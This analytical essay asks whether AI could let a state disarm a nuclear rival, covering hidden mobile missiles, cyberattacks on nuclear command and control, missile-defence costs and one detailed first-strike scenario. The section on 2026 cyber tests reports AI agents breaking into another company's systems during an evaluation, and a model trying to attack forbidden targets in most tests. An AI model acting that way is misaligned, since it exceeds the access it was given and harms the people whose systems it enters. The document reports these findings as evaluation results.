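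Cheap measures can work against a very advanced sensor because they multiply the places and vehicles the attacker has to consider. If each of 100 launchers travels with four decoys that the attacker can't tell apart from it, the attacker needs 2,000 warheads instead of 400. If a launcher could be anywhere under 300 kilometres of netting, the attacker needs 30 warheads to destroy it, however good the satellite images of the netting are.

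But each of these measures has a weakness. Cloth netting hides a truck from cameras but not from radar, and blocking radar takes fine metal mesh. A decoy has to behave like a launcher for years, since an AI reviewing old images might notice which trucks never visit a warhead store. The defender can respond by sending real launchers and decoys through the same tunnel, so the attacker loses track of which is which. Destroying satellites opens useful gaps in coverage if the attacker has a few dozen, but much less useful ones if it has thousands. Jamming may be cheaper. Withington (2022) reports in *Discretion Assured* that Russia already protects its mobile missiles with a range of electronic-warfare systems.

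It also matters whether governments take these steps. MacDonald is right that a model shouldn't assume incompetence, but Russia kept most of its mobile missiles in garrison when Lieber and Press were writing. Hiding also has limits. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American radar system could track China's DF-31 launchers continuously, but concluded that their survival was not guaranteed because the American arsenal was so large.

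The claim that low-technology measures suffice seems about right for a large country with many launchers and the discipline to disperse them. It is weaker for a small country with few roads. It hardly applies to submarines. A looped recording can imitate a submarine cheaply, but the submarine itself is expensive, and its quiet machinery requires precise manufacturing and skilled technicians.

### The price of staying hidden

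Inexpensive measures can still have drawbacks. A launcher that spends more time on public roads, and drives faster, is more likely to crash with a nuclear missile on board, and thieves or saboteurs have more chances to reach it. Dispersal also weakens the government's control. If a crew's radio signals could reveal its position, the government must accept long silences or give the crew some authority in advance. Looser control would be a real sacrifice for China, whose leaders, as Wu explained, have put political control of the weapons ahead of their survivability.

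Some of the countermeasures could also alarm the other side. Launchers leaving their garrisons look much the same whether their owner wants to protect them or fire them. Lalwani calls an attack on satellites provocative and expects it only in a crisis or war, which is when a rival would be most likely to interpret it as the start of a nuclear strike.

The main drawback of bastions for navies is that the ships guarding them are unavailable for other work. Stefanick expects Russia and China to look for mines, sensors and drones that can replace those ships. Bastions can also draw missile submarines into a conventional war. An American captain hunting Chinese attack submarines in a bastion might threaten the missile submarines by accident, and Beijing could mistake that for an attempt to disarm it.

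A state that doubts it can keep its weapons hidden can also build more of them. In the example above, the attacker needs 36 more warheads for each launcher the defender adds, which favours the defender and gives the attacker a reason to enlarge its own arsenal. Fetter and Sankaran note that emerging technologies also offer the hider better deception, communications and warning of attack, so both sides have new technologies to invest in. According to FPRI, the United States, China and Russia are all sharply increasing their investment in hunting mobile missiles. It expects this to lead to more dangerous crises, and to arms races that go beyond what prudent defence requires.

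## Could AI prevent retaliation by disabling command and control?

An attacker that couldn't find every submarine and launcher might still escape retaliation if the order to fire never reached their crews. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that hacking is the most plausible way for AI to threaten a rival's command and control, and the hardest to assess.

### What an attacker has to silence

Retaliation normally requires sensors to detect the attack, leaders to decide how to respond, communications to relay the order, and crews to carry it out. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026) explains that the American system follows an "always/never rule," under which the forces must always be able to fire when the president orders it and must never fire otherwise. An attacker could exploit the second half of the rule, because crews who can't fire without an order will also hold fire if the order never reaches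 them.

Blinding the sensors would help the attacker least. A government without warning can't launch its missiles before the attacker's warheads land, but it will know it has been attacked once they explode, and it can still retaliate with any surviving weapons. Killing the leaders would prevent retaliation only if nobody with the authority to replace them survived. The crews are as hard to reach as their weapons, since many of them are aboard the submarines that the attacker couldn't find. The remaining target is communications, and cutting them would prevent surviving leaders from ordering surviving weapons to be fired.

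Winter-Levy says the attacker has to destroy as much as possible of every component at once, with as little warning as possible. That may be slightly too demanding, because an order has to pass through each step in turn, and breaking one step completely would stop it. But if even a single link at that step still works, it can carry the order.

### How many routes does an order have?

Lalwani's figure of more than 150 systems in the American network is at the low end. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (May 2025) cited an estimate of 204, and by January 2026 the Service was citing one of 250. The totals probably differ mostly because people count differently. None of them measures how many separate routes a launch order can take, because some systems, such as warning radars, can't transmit orders, and two radios may depend on the same satellite.

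Suppose a state has ten independent communication routes and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of cutting each. The attacker then has only about a 35 per cent chance of cutting all ten (0.9^10). But if all ten use equipment with the same flaw, one piece of malware might disable them together. Shared flaws can also hurt the attacker, because a hidden one in its own systems makes a disarming strike less reliable. Winter-Levy expects states to guard against shared flaws in their networks by using different frequencies and software, and by keeping some equipment that isn't digital.

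Some of the backups are hard to attack physically. Lalwani says that some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy points out that AI wouldn't help much, because the hard part is destroying the bunker, not finding it. But a buried headquarters still needs cables and antennas to communicate, and those are easier to destroy.

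Aircraft provide another route. The US Navy's E-6B Mercury connects the president with bombers, missile fields and submarines, according to NAVAIR's *Providing nuclear communications link now, future* (2022). It can also launch America's silo-based missiles from the air, as IBTimes UK's *US Forces Rehearse Nuclear Crisis Response With E-6B 'Doomsday Planes' and B-52s* explains, so destroying the launch centres on the ground would not disable the missiles. Lalwani adds that the curvature of the earth limits how far away radar can track such aircraft. A radar at ground level can see an aircraft at an altitude of 10 kilometres only within about 400 kilometres. Satellites don't have that limit, and Winter-Levy accepts that AI might make airborne and mobile land-based command posts easier to target, as well as the satellites that warn of an attack.

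The network is also changing in ways that may help hackers. Hays writes that engineers built many of its components with analogue technology and are only now replacing them with digital systems. He expects the new systems to be faster and more resilient, but also to have software and supply-chain weaknesses that the old equipment lacked or had in a different form. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Primer The United States Nuclear Command Control and Communications NC3 Operations* (2026) adds that new ways to disrupt nuclear communications have appeared since the Cold War, and that more states are willing to use them. Backups that worked well during the Cold War may therefore need testing again.

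### Orders that don't depend on the government

Some states have arranged for retaliation even if their government can no longer order it. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that if British submarine commanders conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, they open a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may tell them to retaliate. The letters make Britain unusually hard to disarm by cutting communications, because an attacker can't hack a letter that is already on board and would have to attack without knowing what it says.

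Winter-Levy described a Cold War Soviet system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, designed to retaliate automatically if it detected signs that an attack had destroyed the country's leadership. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of it Russia would use today, but an attacker planning to kill Russia's leaders would have to consider that their deaths might trigger the launch it was trying to prevent.

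Both arrangements respond to destruction, so a cyberattack that cut off London or Moscow without harming anyone might not activate them. A British captain who had lost contact with headquarters but could still hear civilian radio would have good reason to think the country had survived. The surviving government could work on restoring contact. If the attacker followed up with nuclear weapons, the letters and Perimeter would become relevant again. An attacker might do better to imitate normal messages than to cut them off, but would need the codes as well as access to the network.

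According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand, an automatic retaliation system, to deter nuclear attacks on Washington. Such a system would make killing the president less useful to an attacker, but a fault or an intruder could set it off and start a nuclear war.

### What is a temporary failure worth?

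Fearon's main objection, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is that disabling a rival's communications only gains the attacker time to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Some weapons take much longer to destroy than others, so the strength of this objection depends on which weapons the rival has.

A land-based missile reaches its target in less than an hour, so paralyzing a rival's command and control for an hour could keep its silo-based missiles in the ground, and its mobile launchers and bombers at their bases, until the attacker's warheads arrived. Lieber and Press's 2006 model assumed that Russia would launch nothing in time, and such paralysis might make that assumption true. It would be most dangerous to a state that keeps most of its weapons at known locations and relies on launching them on warning.

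An hour is far too short to find submarines at sea. In Stefanick's example, even a thousand hunters would need almost two days to find a moving submarine. Unless the attacker was already following every submarine, the rival would have that long to repair its transmitters or find another way to send the order to retaliate.

Malware could also damage the weapons themselves. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, showed that code can have physical effects. Fearon expects this kind of damage to be temporary too, but accepts that replacing destroyed forces could take a long time. An AI strategist could add that a superintelligence might keep breaking into the network as fast as technicians repaired it. That would be a serious problem for a government with only digital links. A government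 that could send an officer to a missile garrison with written orders could get round this on land, but not at sea.

### Cutting the connections

Fearon proposes stricter air-gapping, although he thinks nuclear systems must already be isolated to a significant degree. Isolation would make an attack harder, since malware that got in might have to work without further instructions from its makers. But an isolated computer still needs updates, spare parts and people to maintain it, and any of these can bring malware in. Stuxnet is generally thought to have reached its target on a removable drive.

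Isolation can't protect every link, because submarines and mobile launchers need to receive orders from a distance. Fearon's printed tables of random codes would help here. Suppose an order is valid only if it includes the right eight-character code, chosen at random from 26 letters and ten digits. There are about 2.8 trillion possibilities (36^8), and a superintelligence has no better chance of guessing the right one than anyone else, so it would have to steal the table.

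The codes would stop an attacker from forging an order but not from jamming a real one. Fearon's proposal therefore answers the fear that AI could take over a rival's weapons better than the fear that it could block orders to them. A state can defend against jamming by having more transmitters, on more frequencies, than the attacker can block at once.

Governments may not isolate their systems as thoroughly as Fearon recommends. Hays says the American modernisation has to fit a wider Pentagon effort to connect command systems across the armed services. Connections make a network faster and more useful, but they also give attackers more possible ways in.

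Defenders can use AI too. Scharre and Depp (2026) report that the Pentagon has made some progress in using AI to protect nuclear command networks, although nuclear uses are getting lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Fearon expects any leap in AI's ability to attack networks to bring a similar leap in its ability to defend them, so the net effect would be unclear if both sides had it. A state could not count on that defensive improvement if only its rival had superintelligence.

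### Getting caught

An attacker who can't test malware on the rival's real network also has to keep it hidden there until the day of the strike. If the chance of discovery is 1 per cent a week, the rival has about a 41 per cent chance of finding it within a year (1 − 0.99^52). The attacker could reduce that risk by breaking in at the last moment, but would know less about whether the malware worked. The rival can at least practise using its own network, as US Strategic Command does in its annual Global Thunder exercise.

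Winter-Levy warns that anything resembling a cyberattack on nuclear command and control could set off an escalating crisis. Spies and saboteurs need much the same access, so a government that found an intruder might not be able to tell espionage from preparation for a first strike. A cautious government would tend to assume the worst and disperse its missiles, making them harder to destroy.

A government that no longer trusted its communications might also let lower-ranking officers decide to launch. Winter-Levy says this could make retaliation more secure but increase the risk of an accident. The attacker would face that risk too, because if officers already had that authority, cutting their communications would prevent the government from telling them to stop. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads Strategic Command, warned in August 2026 that AI could help adversaries improve cyberattacks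 in ways that leave less time for decisions and raise the risk of escalation, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*.

### The 2026 cyber tests

In April 2026, a month after Winter-Levy and Lalwani's interview, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute reports that Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish. The attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all of them in three of its ten attempts.

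In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had succeeded in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, that improvement could be due to chance. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. In February, the institute had estimated from a separate set of shorter tasks that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did much better than that trend predicted.

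These simulations leave out most of what would protect a nuclear network. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. If each of the 32 steps had even a 2 per cent chance of alerting a defender, an attacker who completed them all would go unnoticed only about half the time (0.98^32). The institute says it can't tell from the April results whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

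In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

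This is the company's own assessment, and it describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". An isolated military system denies that access. The browser attack began when the browser opened a file, and somebody would have to get such a file into a nuclear command post. Attackers can study ordinary browsers and operating systems for as long as they like, but they may never see a copy of the software in a rival's missile control centre. Astra's results are more worrying, though, if that centre runs a commercial operating system.

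The 2026 results support Winter-Levy's view that hacking is the most plausible route, because AI can now do work that used to require scarce experts. A government can no longer assume that a flaw in its network will go undiscovered because few people have the skill to find it. But neither set of results shows that AI could cross an air gap, stay hidden for months and then disable every communications link at a chosen time, so his view that hacking is also the hardest route to assess still holds.

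An attacker would also need an AI that stayed within its orders, since one unauthorised move inside a nuclear network could reveal the whole operation. After its agents broke into another company's systems during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI tested whether its models would attack forbidden targets. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

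The defender has a large advantage in using such models because it has the plans and source code of its own network. Lalwani recommends that governments review their nuclear systems rigorously for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit. They would then have to fix any they found, and Hays says that too many responsibilities for the American network are split among different organisations, which could delay repairs long enough for a rival to find the same flaw.

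## Would nuclear weapons still get through a near-perfect missile defence?

If some of a rival's weapons survive a first strike and their crews receive the order to fire, the state that struck first can still try to shoot down what they launch. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that American defences would probably stop a single intercontinental missile, but their success rate would fall dramatically against a barrage. A state that led in AI would have to improve enormously on those defences, and better software would provide only part of that improvement.

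### Half an hour

A long-range missile burns its engines for the first few minutes and then releases its warheads, which coast through space for about 20 minutes before falling through the atmosphere onto their targets. In that time the leader has to detect the launch, track the warheads, tell them apart from decoys and hit them.

AI can improve detection least, because infrared satellites can already detect a missile's hot exhaust. Fetter and Sankaran think large constellations of small satellites could replace the few big ones used now. That would make the warning system harder to destroy, but it wouldn't give the leader much more time.

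Software helps more with tracking. Gravity determines the path of a coasting warhead, so a computer with good measurements can predict its position ten minutes ahead. Winter-Levy expects AI to improve these predictions and to speed up decisions after a launch. If a decision took two seconds instead of two minutes, the defender might have time for a second shot at some of the warheads.

Decoys are a harder problem because space has no air to slow light objects down, so a balloon keeps pace with a heavy warhead. Machine learning might pick out small differences in how the two reflect radar or give off heat, but Winter-Levy points out that it would have to learn from data about the rival's decoys. The rival can hide that data, and could manipulate its missile tests to mislead any algorithm trained on them.

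CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* cautions that recent combat has overturned many assumptions about how easily states can develop decoys and similar devices. But this warning seems to be mostly about Iran and North Korea. Russia and China, the rivals AI strategists usually have in mind, have already put countermeasures in their nuclear arsenals.

### What 99 per cent leaves

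Suppose the rival launches 300 warheads, and the leader's defence has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. On average three get through, and the chance of stopping all 300 is only about 5 per cent (0.99^300). For a 95 per cent chance of stopping them all, the defence could miss no more than about one warhead in 5,800.

Decoys make this much more expensive. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting its target, three of them together miss 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2^3), so 900 interceptors would stop slightly more than 99 per cent of 300 warheads. If nine convincing decoys travel with each warhead, the leader has 3,000 objects to shoot at and needs 9,000 interceptors. AI software that correctly dismissed 90 per cent of the decoys would cut that number to 1,710. But if the same software mistook 2 per cent of the real warheads for decoys, the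 leader would let six warheads through without firing at them, however many interceptors it had bought.

Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers the physics and engineering obstacles to a perfect missile defence "even worse" than those to a splendid first strike. That seems right if the defence has to stop a whole arsenal, but it is less clear if the defence only has to stop the weapons that a first strike missed.

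### Shooting from orbit

The leader could avoid most of the decoy problem by hitting missiles while their engines are still burning, before they release any decoys. Interceptors would have to be close by, which for a launch deep inside Russia or China means in orbit overhead. Golden Dome, the national missile defence that President Trump ordered in 2025, includes orbital interceptors.

Interceptors in low orbit circle the earth, so only a few are near a given launch site at any moment. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* cites an estimate by the Congressional Budget Office, Congress's nonpartisan budget analysts, that stopping ten missiles from orbit would take nearly 8,000 interceptors, or almost 800 per missile. If the rival kept its missiles close together and launched them at once, the leader would need several hundred more interceptors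 for each missile the rival added.

Pimpale explains the difficulty with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of an extra weapon with the price of neutralising it. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. Orbital interceptors could make the ratio worse. Even if AI made each one as cheap as a Starlink satellite, which Fetter and Sankaran price at about $250,000, 800 of them would cost $200 million before launch costs. The rival would have the advantage as long as it could build another missile for less than that.

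But launch costs are falling quickly. Fetter and Sankaran put the cost of reaching low orbit at about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle and about $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and think SpaceX's Starship might bring it down to $500. The Reagan Foundation's *The End of Sanctuary* notes that in 2004 the American Physical Society judged orbital interceptors impractical because American industry couldn't build a thousand of them or launch them fast enough, an objection that is now out of date. Aschenbrenner's robot factories, making thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile, would also meet the CBO's figure. A bad cost-exchange ratio is a strong argument against missile defence between states of similar wealth, but a much weaker one if the leader's economy is a hundred times larger.

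### The $3.5 trillion estimate

In an interview recorded on 24 November 2025, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was talking about spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might block North Korea's missiles but definitely not Russia's. Two months earlier, Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, had published an estimate of $3.6 trillion over 20 years, which is probably where Winter-Levy's figure came from.

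However, Harrison's system was meant to stop much more than a North Korean attack. Erwin (2025), in *The spreadsheet behind the Golden Dome sticker shock*, reports that the $3.6 trillion was for a "robust all-threat defense". The North Korean comparison fits an earlier CBO estimate of up to $542 billion, which assumed an attack by only one or two North Korean missiles, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Golden Dome Fact Sheet* (2026). The $3.5 trillion figure also wasn't the government's own. Trump had promised a system "very close to 100 percent" effective for about $175 billion, as Harrison (2025) recounts in *Golden Dome is a Trillion Dollar Gambit*.

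In May 2026, the CBO published a new estimate that Trump's Golden Dome would cost $1.2 trillion (Hussein, *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026). Buying the system accounts for just over $1 trillion of that (Reason, *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals*, 2026).

| Estimate | Cost | What the money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, May 2025 | $175 billion | Near-complete protection in about three years |
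| CBO, May 2025 | $161–542 billion over 20 years | Orbital interceptors for one or two North Korean missiles |
| Harrison, September 2025 | $3.6 trillion over 20 years | Defence against all threats, still less than 100 per cent effective |
| CBO, May 2026 | $1.2 trillion over 20 years | A ground- and space-based system based on Trump's 2025 order |

Winter-Levy seems to have applied Harrison's cost figure to the CBO's North Korean mission, so he greatly overstated the cost of stopping North Korea. His point about Russia still holds, because even Harrison's $3.6 trillion system would let some weapons through.

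Getting closer to 100 per cent costs even more. Futurism's *Sky Based Pie System* reports that the American Enterprise Institute's figures for that goal go up to 85,400 orbital interceptors and $6 trillion, or about $70 million per interceptor. If automated factories and cheap launches cut that price to a tenth, the total would be $600 billion, half of what the CBO expects Golden Dome to cost. Pimpale argues that deterrence has lasted because defeating it was prohibitively expensive, not physically impossible. At a tenth of the price, a leader that AI had made much richer might be able to afford even 100,000 or so interceptors, but it would have to launch them where rivals could see them.

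### What the rival does meanwhile

Winter-Levy says that missile defences take years to build and that the other side would respond in the meantime. It could launch from unexpected directions, switch to missiles that manoeuvre, add decoys that cost less than the defender's interceptors, or attack the defence itself. He refers listeners to the physicist Laura Grego, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, for an analysis of how offence and defence would respond to each other.

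Attacking the defence could work particularly well against interceptors in orbit. The rival would only have to destroy the satellites close enough to intercept its missiles when it launched, not all 85,400. Such an attack would reveal that a launch was coming, but a state that has already suffered a nuclear strike has little reason to hide that it's about to retaliate.

Grego (2019), in *We Can't Count on Missile Defense to Defeat Incoming Nukes*, argued that interceptors frequently fail in tests and that building them could increase the risk of mass destruction. A superintelligence might fix the failures, but this would make the second problem more serious, because rivals have more to fear from a defence that works. *One Step Back, Two Steps Forward* describes how this could lead to an arms race. A credible homeland defence suggests to rivals that its owner wants to be able to attack them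 safely, so they build more offensive weapons, and the owner then has to improve the defence.

Some strategists reject this reasoning. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls the idea that missile defences are destabilising a dated Cold War notion. It supports Golden Dome and argues that the system should protect Americans against Russia and China. But the Soviet Union worked out how to overwhelm Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative for 5 per cent of what that system would have cost, according to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Could Cost $3.6 Trillion* (2025).

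Russia has also responded to defences that didn't yet threaten it. Russell, in *Diverging Objectives*, notes that Vladimir Putin announced several unconventional nuclear weapons intended to counter missile defence. One of them is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that steers itself and can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon thinks Russian worries about American missile defence, and about America's withdrawal from the treaty that had limited it, contributed to Poseidon's development. American defences at the time could have stopped at most a small part of Russia's arsenal. A government that worries this early may well have alternatives ready before the country leading in AI finishes its missile defence.

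### Other ways to deliver a bomb

Fearon argues that near-perfect missile defence would push states towards weapons it can't stop. Besides smuggling, he mentions undersea vehicles that submarines or commercial ships could release near ports, and weapons hidden in advance in the oceans or remote orbits. He also lists hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at high speed, and fractional orbital bombardment, in which a warhead enters orbit and comes down before completing a circuit, so it can approach from an unexpected direction.

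Hypersonic and orbital weapons would be the closest substitutes for ordinary missiles. The government keeps them at home and under its control in peacetime, and they arrive quickly. An object travelling at 20 times the speed of sound covers about 400 kilometres a minute, so a 10-degree turn puts it about 70 kilometres from where the leader expected it a minute later. Random turns would be as hard to predict as Fearon's coin flips. Fearon says that large numbers of these weapons would "almost surely" make the tracking problem computationally impossible. That looks too strong, because an object that sensors track continuously doesn't have to be identified again after each turn. The greater difficulty is that an interceptor needs time and fuel to follow each turn.

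Manoeuvring weapons still need rockets to launch them. An interceptor in orbit could hit the rocket while its engines were burning, before the weapon began manoeuvring. Manoeuvring is therefore a poor defence against a dense constellation of orbital interceptors, though it works well against interceptors on the ground.

Poseidon is a torpedo, so it doesn't need a rocket. At 100 kilometres an hour, a torpedo would need more than four days to travel 10,000 kilometres. Slow retaliation can still deter, since losing a city is just as bad if it happens a few days later. But the delay gives the leader time to hunt the torpedo and to threaten further strikes unless the rival calls it back. A fast torpedo is also noisy, and it would be heading for the waters where the leader's sensors work best. Undersea weapons also can't reach inland targets, so they threaten New York much more than Moscow and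 are more useful to Russia than to the United States.

Smuggled weapons would be the least dependable. The rival would have to place them before a war, because getting them across a border once it had started would be much harder. Fearon points to drug smuggling and to the drones that Ukraine smuggled deep into Russia for a recent attack on Russian airfields. But drug gangs can accept losing some shipments, and a captured drone wouldn't start a nuclear war, whereas a captured nuclear weapon might.

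Suppose a rival hides ten devices, and the leader has a 5 per cent chance of finding each one in any year. Within five years, the leader has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one, but only about one chance in three million of finding all ten. The leader could therefore never be sure it was safe, which is what Fearon's argument requires. However, the leader would almost certainly find a nuclear bomb in one of its own cities, which would create a crisis for the rival. The leader might take the discovery as the start of an attack, and it would search much harder for the other devices.

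Hidden bombs deter only if the leader believes they exist, but any proof the rival offers might help the leader find them. The rival could claim to have hidden some without offering proof, and the leader couldn't disprove the claim but might act as though it were false. The rival would also have to rely on agents abroad to guard the devices for years without losing, selling or setting off any of them. Weapons in orbit or on the seabed wouldn't need guards in an enemy city, but treaties ban stationing them in orbit or on the seabed beyond coastal waters, and other states can track objects in orbit.

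## What is the most detailed case that an AI leader could disarm a rival?

Most of the claims that nuclear strategists have criticised take up a few sentences in longer works about AI. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who used to work on AI evaluations, has sketched the whole operation, from the first missile launch to the interceptors that would shoot down whatever survived. He published a short version in June 2026 and gives the details in a companion post. His plan requires both a surprise attack and a missile defence so large that building it would probably alert the rival.

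### Cheaper engineering

Pimpale sets his scenario in the mid-2030s and doesn't assume superintelligence. In the scenario, AI does nearly all routine office work and most programming, and either the United States or China has a clear lead in AI. Russia appears only as a target, because it has no significant AI industry. The leader wins by making engineering so cheap that it can afford several military megaprojects at once, nearly all based on known technology.

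In the June article, Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. His evidence includes the financial filings of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 per cent on finance, legal work, sales and the like. He regards nearly all of this as mental work that AI could take over.

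The other 31 to 51 per cent goes mainly to building and launching rockets. If AI made everything else free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, building and launch costs, which cover welders, technicians and purchased parts, would also have to fall by 68 to 80 per cent. Pimpale answers that much of the price of a part pays for engineering and testing. That is plausible for a satellite's electronics, but less so for metal and welders' wages.

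Some of the savings also don't depend on AI. Pimpale thinks a company like SpaceX could build America's $70 million ground-based interceptor for about a quarter of that price without any AI, and that AI would then cut the cost about sixfold, to about $3 million. A rival with efficient factories could also make the savings that don't require AI, and use them to build more missiles.

### The attack

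Pimpale's preferred version is a surprise attack in peacetime, and he borrows much of it from the 2006 model of such an attack on Russia. Submarines would gather near the rival's coast. Some would stay out past their return dates while their replacements left on schedule, so that the rival saw only a few late boats. The submarines would fire first, on flattened trajectories that shorten a missile's flight time. He expects their missiles to hit inland targets within about ten minutes, while the rival's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response.

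These first missiles would destroy bomber bases, the garrisons of mobile launchers and many of the silos. Missiles from the attacker's own territory would hit the remaining silos a few minutes later. Cyberattacks and jamming would slow the rival's response. Killing the rival's leaders might delay the response by another ten minutes, but Pimpale has doubts about doing so because it would kill the people who could surrender.

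The flight times are a little uncertain, because a missile covers 3,000 kilometres in ten minutes in the companion post but only 2,000 in the June article. The first figure requires an average speed of 5 kilometres a second, including the time spent accelerating, so the second looks more reliable. China would have a few more minutes to launch missiles from silos farther inland. Pimpale cites a Chinese military text that allows a launch before the enemy's warheads explode, but he suspects governments would wait for at least one explosion anyway.

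He would replace today's warheads with much smaller ones to make the strike easier for a government to contemplate. He writes that five kilotons would be enough to destroy a silo if half of the warheads landed within 50 metres of it, and 0.3 kilotons would be enough if half landed within 10 to 15 metres. These figures are consistent, because destructive radius grows with the cube root of yield. The smaller warhead's radius is about 2.6 times shorter, so an accuracy of about 20 metres would make up for the lower yield.

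His estimate of tens of thousands of deaths is shakier because it mainly covers damage around silos. He cites a 1986 simulation of an attack on the United States in which the blasts at silos killed 100,000 to 200,000 people immediately, while those at bomber bases killed 4.2 to 6.7 million because airfields tend to be closer to cities. Smaller warheads would reduce the deaths around bomber bases too, but he doesn't estimate by how much.

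### Launchers in their garrisons

Much of the debate about mobile launchers concerns how to track them on the road. Pimpale avoids this problem by pointing out that Russia and China keep their launchers in garrison in peacetime, so a surprise attack would catch them parked at known locations. Destroying 100 launchers on the road could take 3,600 warheads, but 30 or 40 might be enough if the launchers were parked at ten bases. Netting, decoy vehicles and faster trucks would do little to protect launchers still at their bases.

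This is probably Pimpale's best argument, but its premise is less certain than he makes it sound. Podvig disagreed with Lieber and Press in 2006 about how often Russian launchers patrolled, and Pimpale gives no patrol figures that would settle the disagreement.

A few launchers away from base would be enough to make the attack fail. If each of 100 launchers is away 3 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are at base on a given day is only about 5 per cent (0.97^100). The attacker could wait for such a day, but recognising it would require counting launchers inside closed sheds.

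The argument also works only when there is no crisis, because launchers leave their bases during one. Yet a crisis is just when a leader might have a reason to strike, as James Wirtz objected to the 2006 model. Pimpale mostly leaves motive aside, saying he is assessing technical rather than political feasibility.

### Submarines at sea

With the launchers parked, the attacker would have only a handful of submarines left to find, and could destroy them fairly easily once it had found them. According to Pimpale, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a submarine 2.25 miles (3.6 kilometres) away, and a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour travels less than 2 kilometres in ten minutes.

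To find a rival's submarines, he would combine better sonar, radar satellites to detect wakes, laser satellites to detect hulls, and underwater drones to follow whatever the other sensors find. He accepts that none of these is decisive alone and that no country can find all of a rival's submarines today. But he thinks a state with a large enough lead in AI could build the system in two to four years.

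Cloud blocks the lasers, as Stefanick pointed out, but Pimpale replies that an attacker can wait for good weather. If five submarines are in separate areas, each with a 50 per cent chance of clear sky, all five areas are clear about one day in 32, which is often enough. If cloud covers each area 80 per cent of the time, this happens only about once in eight and a half years. The submarines would also have to be within 200 metres of the surface, the limit Pimpale gives for existing lasers, and the launchers would have to be in their garrisons on the same day.

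He doesn't require the attacker to find every submarine, since it could try to jam the orders to any it missed. America's airborne transmitters for reaching submarines radiate about 200 kilowatts, compared with 1.8 megawatts for those on land, so he thinks an attacker with powerful ground stations could overpower the airborne signals. If the orders got through, the attacker would have to rely on missile defence, which he calls "what makes the whole scheme viable".

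The case depends most on this step. By his figures, a single missed submarine could fire 10 to 20 missiles with up to eight warheads each, so the defence might have to stop as many as 160 warheads even if everything else had gone to plan.

### From 44 interceptors to 100,000

The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead. If failures are independent, four interceptors fired at one warhead stop it 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.45^4), close to the 97 per cent that President Trump cited in 2017. At four per warhead, the 44 interceptors could engage 11 warheads, with a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all. Pimpale concludes that this is inadequate, and the exact percentage doesn't change that conclusion, because even 44 perfect interceptors couldn't stop 160 warheads.

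He would add hundreds of cheap ground-based interceptors, each carrying tens of small kill vehicles that steer into the warheads. He thinks these could very probably stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. If each kill vehicle had a 55 per cent chance of stopping its warhead, the defence would need 11 per warhead, or about 3,500, for a 95 per cent chance of stopping all 320. At 20 kill vehicles per interceptor, that would take 176 interceptors. They would cost about $530 million at his price of $3 million each. Giving each one its own silo would add $3.7 billion at today's prices.

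The calculation holds as long as failures are independent and the kill vehicles aren't chasing decoys. Pimpale proposes using lasers to identify decoys. A pulse would vaporise a little of an object's surface, which would push a light decoy off course but barely move a heavy warhead.

The second addition is a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, although the June article mentions only "tens of thousands". He estimates that it would cost roughly $20 billion. Each interceptor would weigh a tonne and cost $100,000 to build and another $100,000 to launch, at $100 per kilogram. For comparison, Congress provided $25 billion for air and missile defence in 2025, according to the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *CBO Tells Merkley*.

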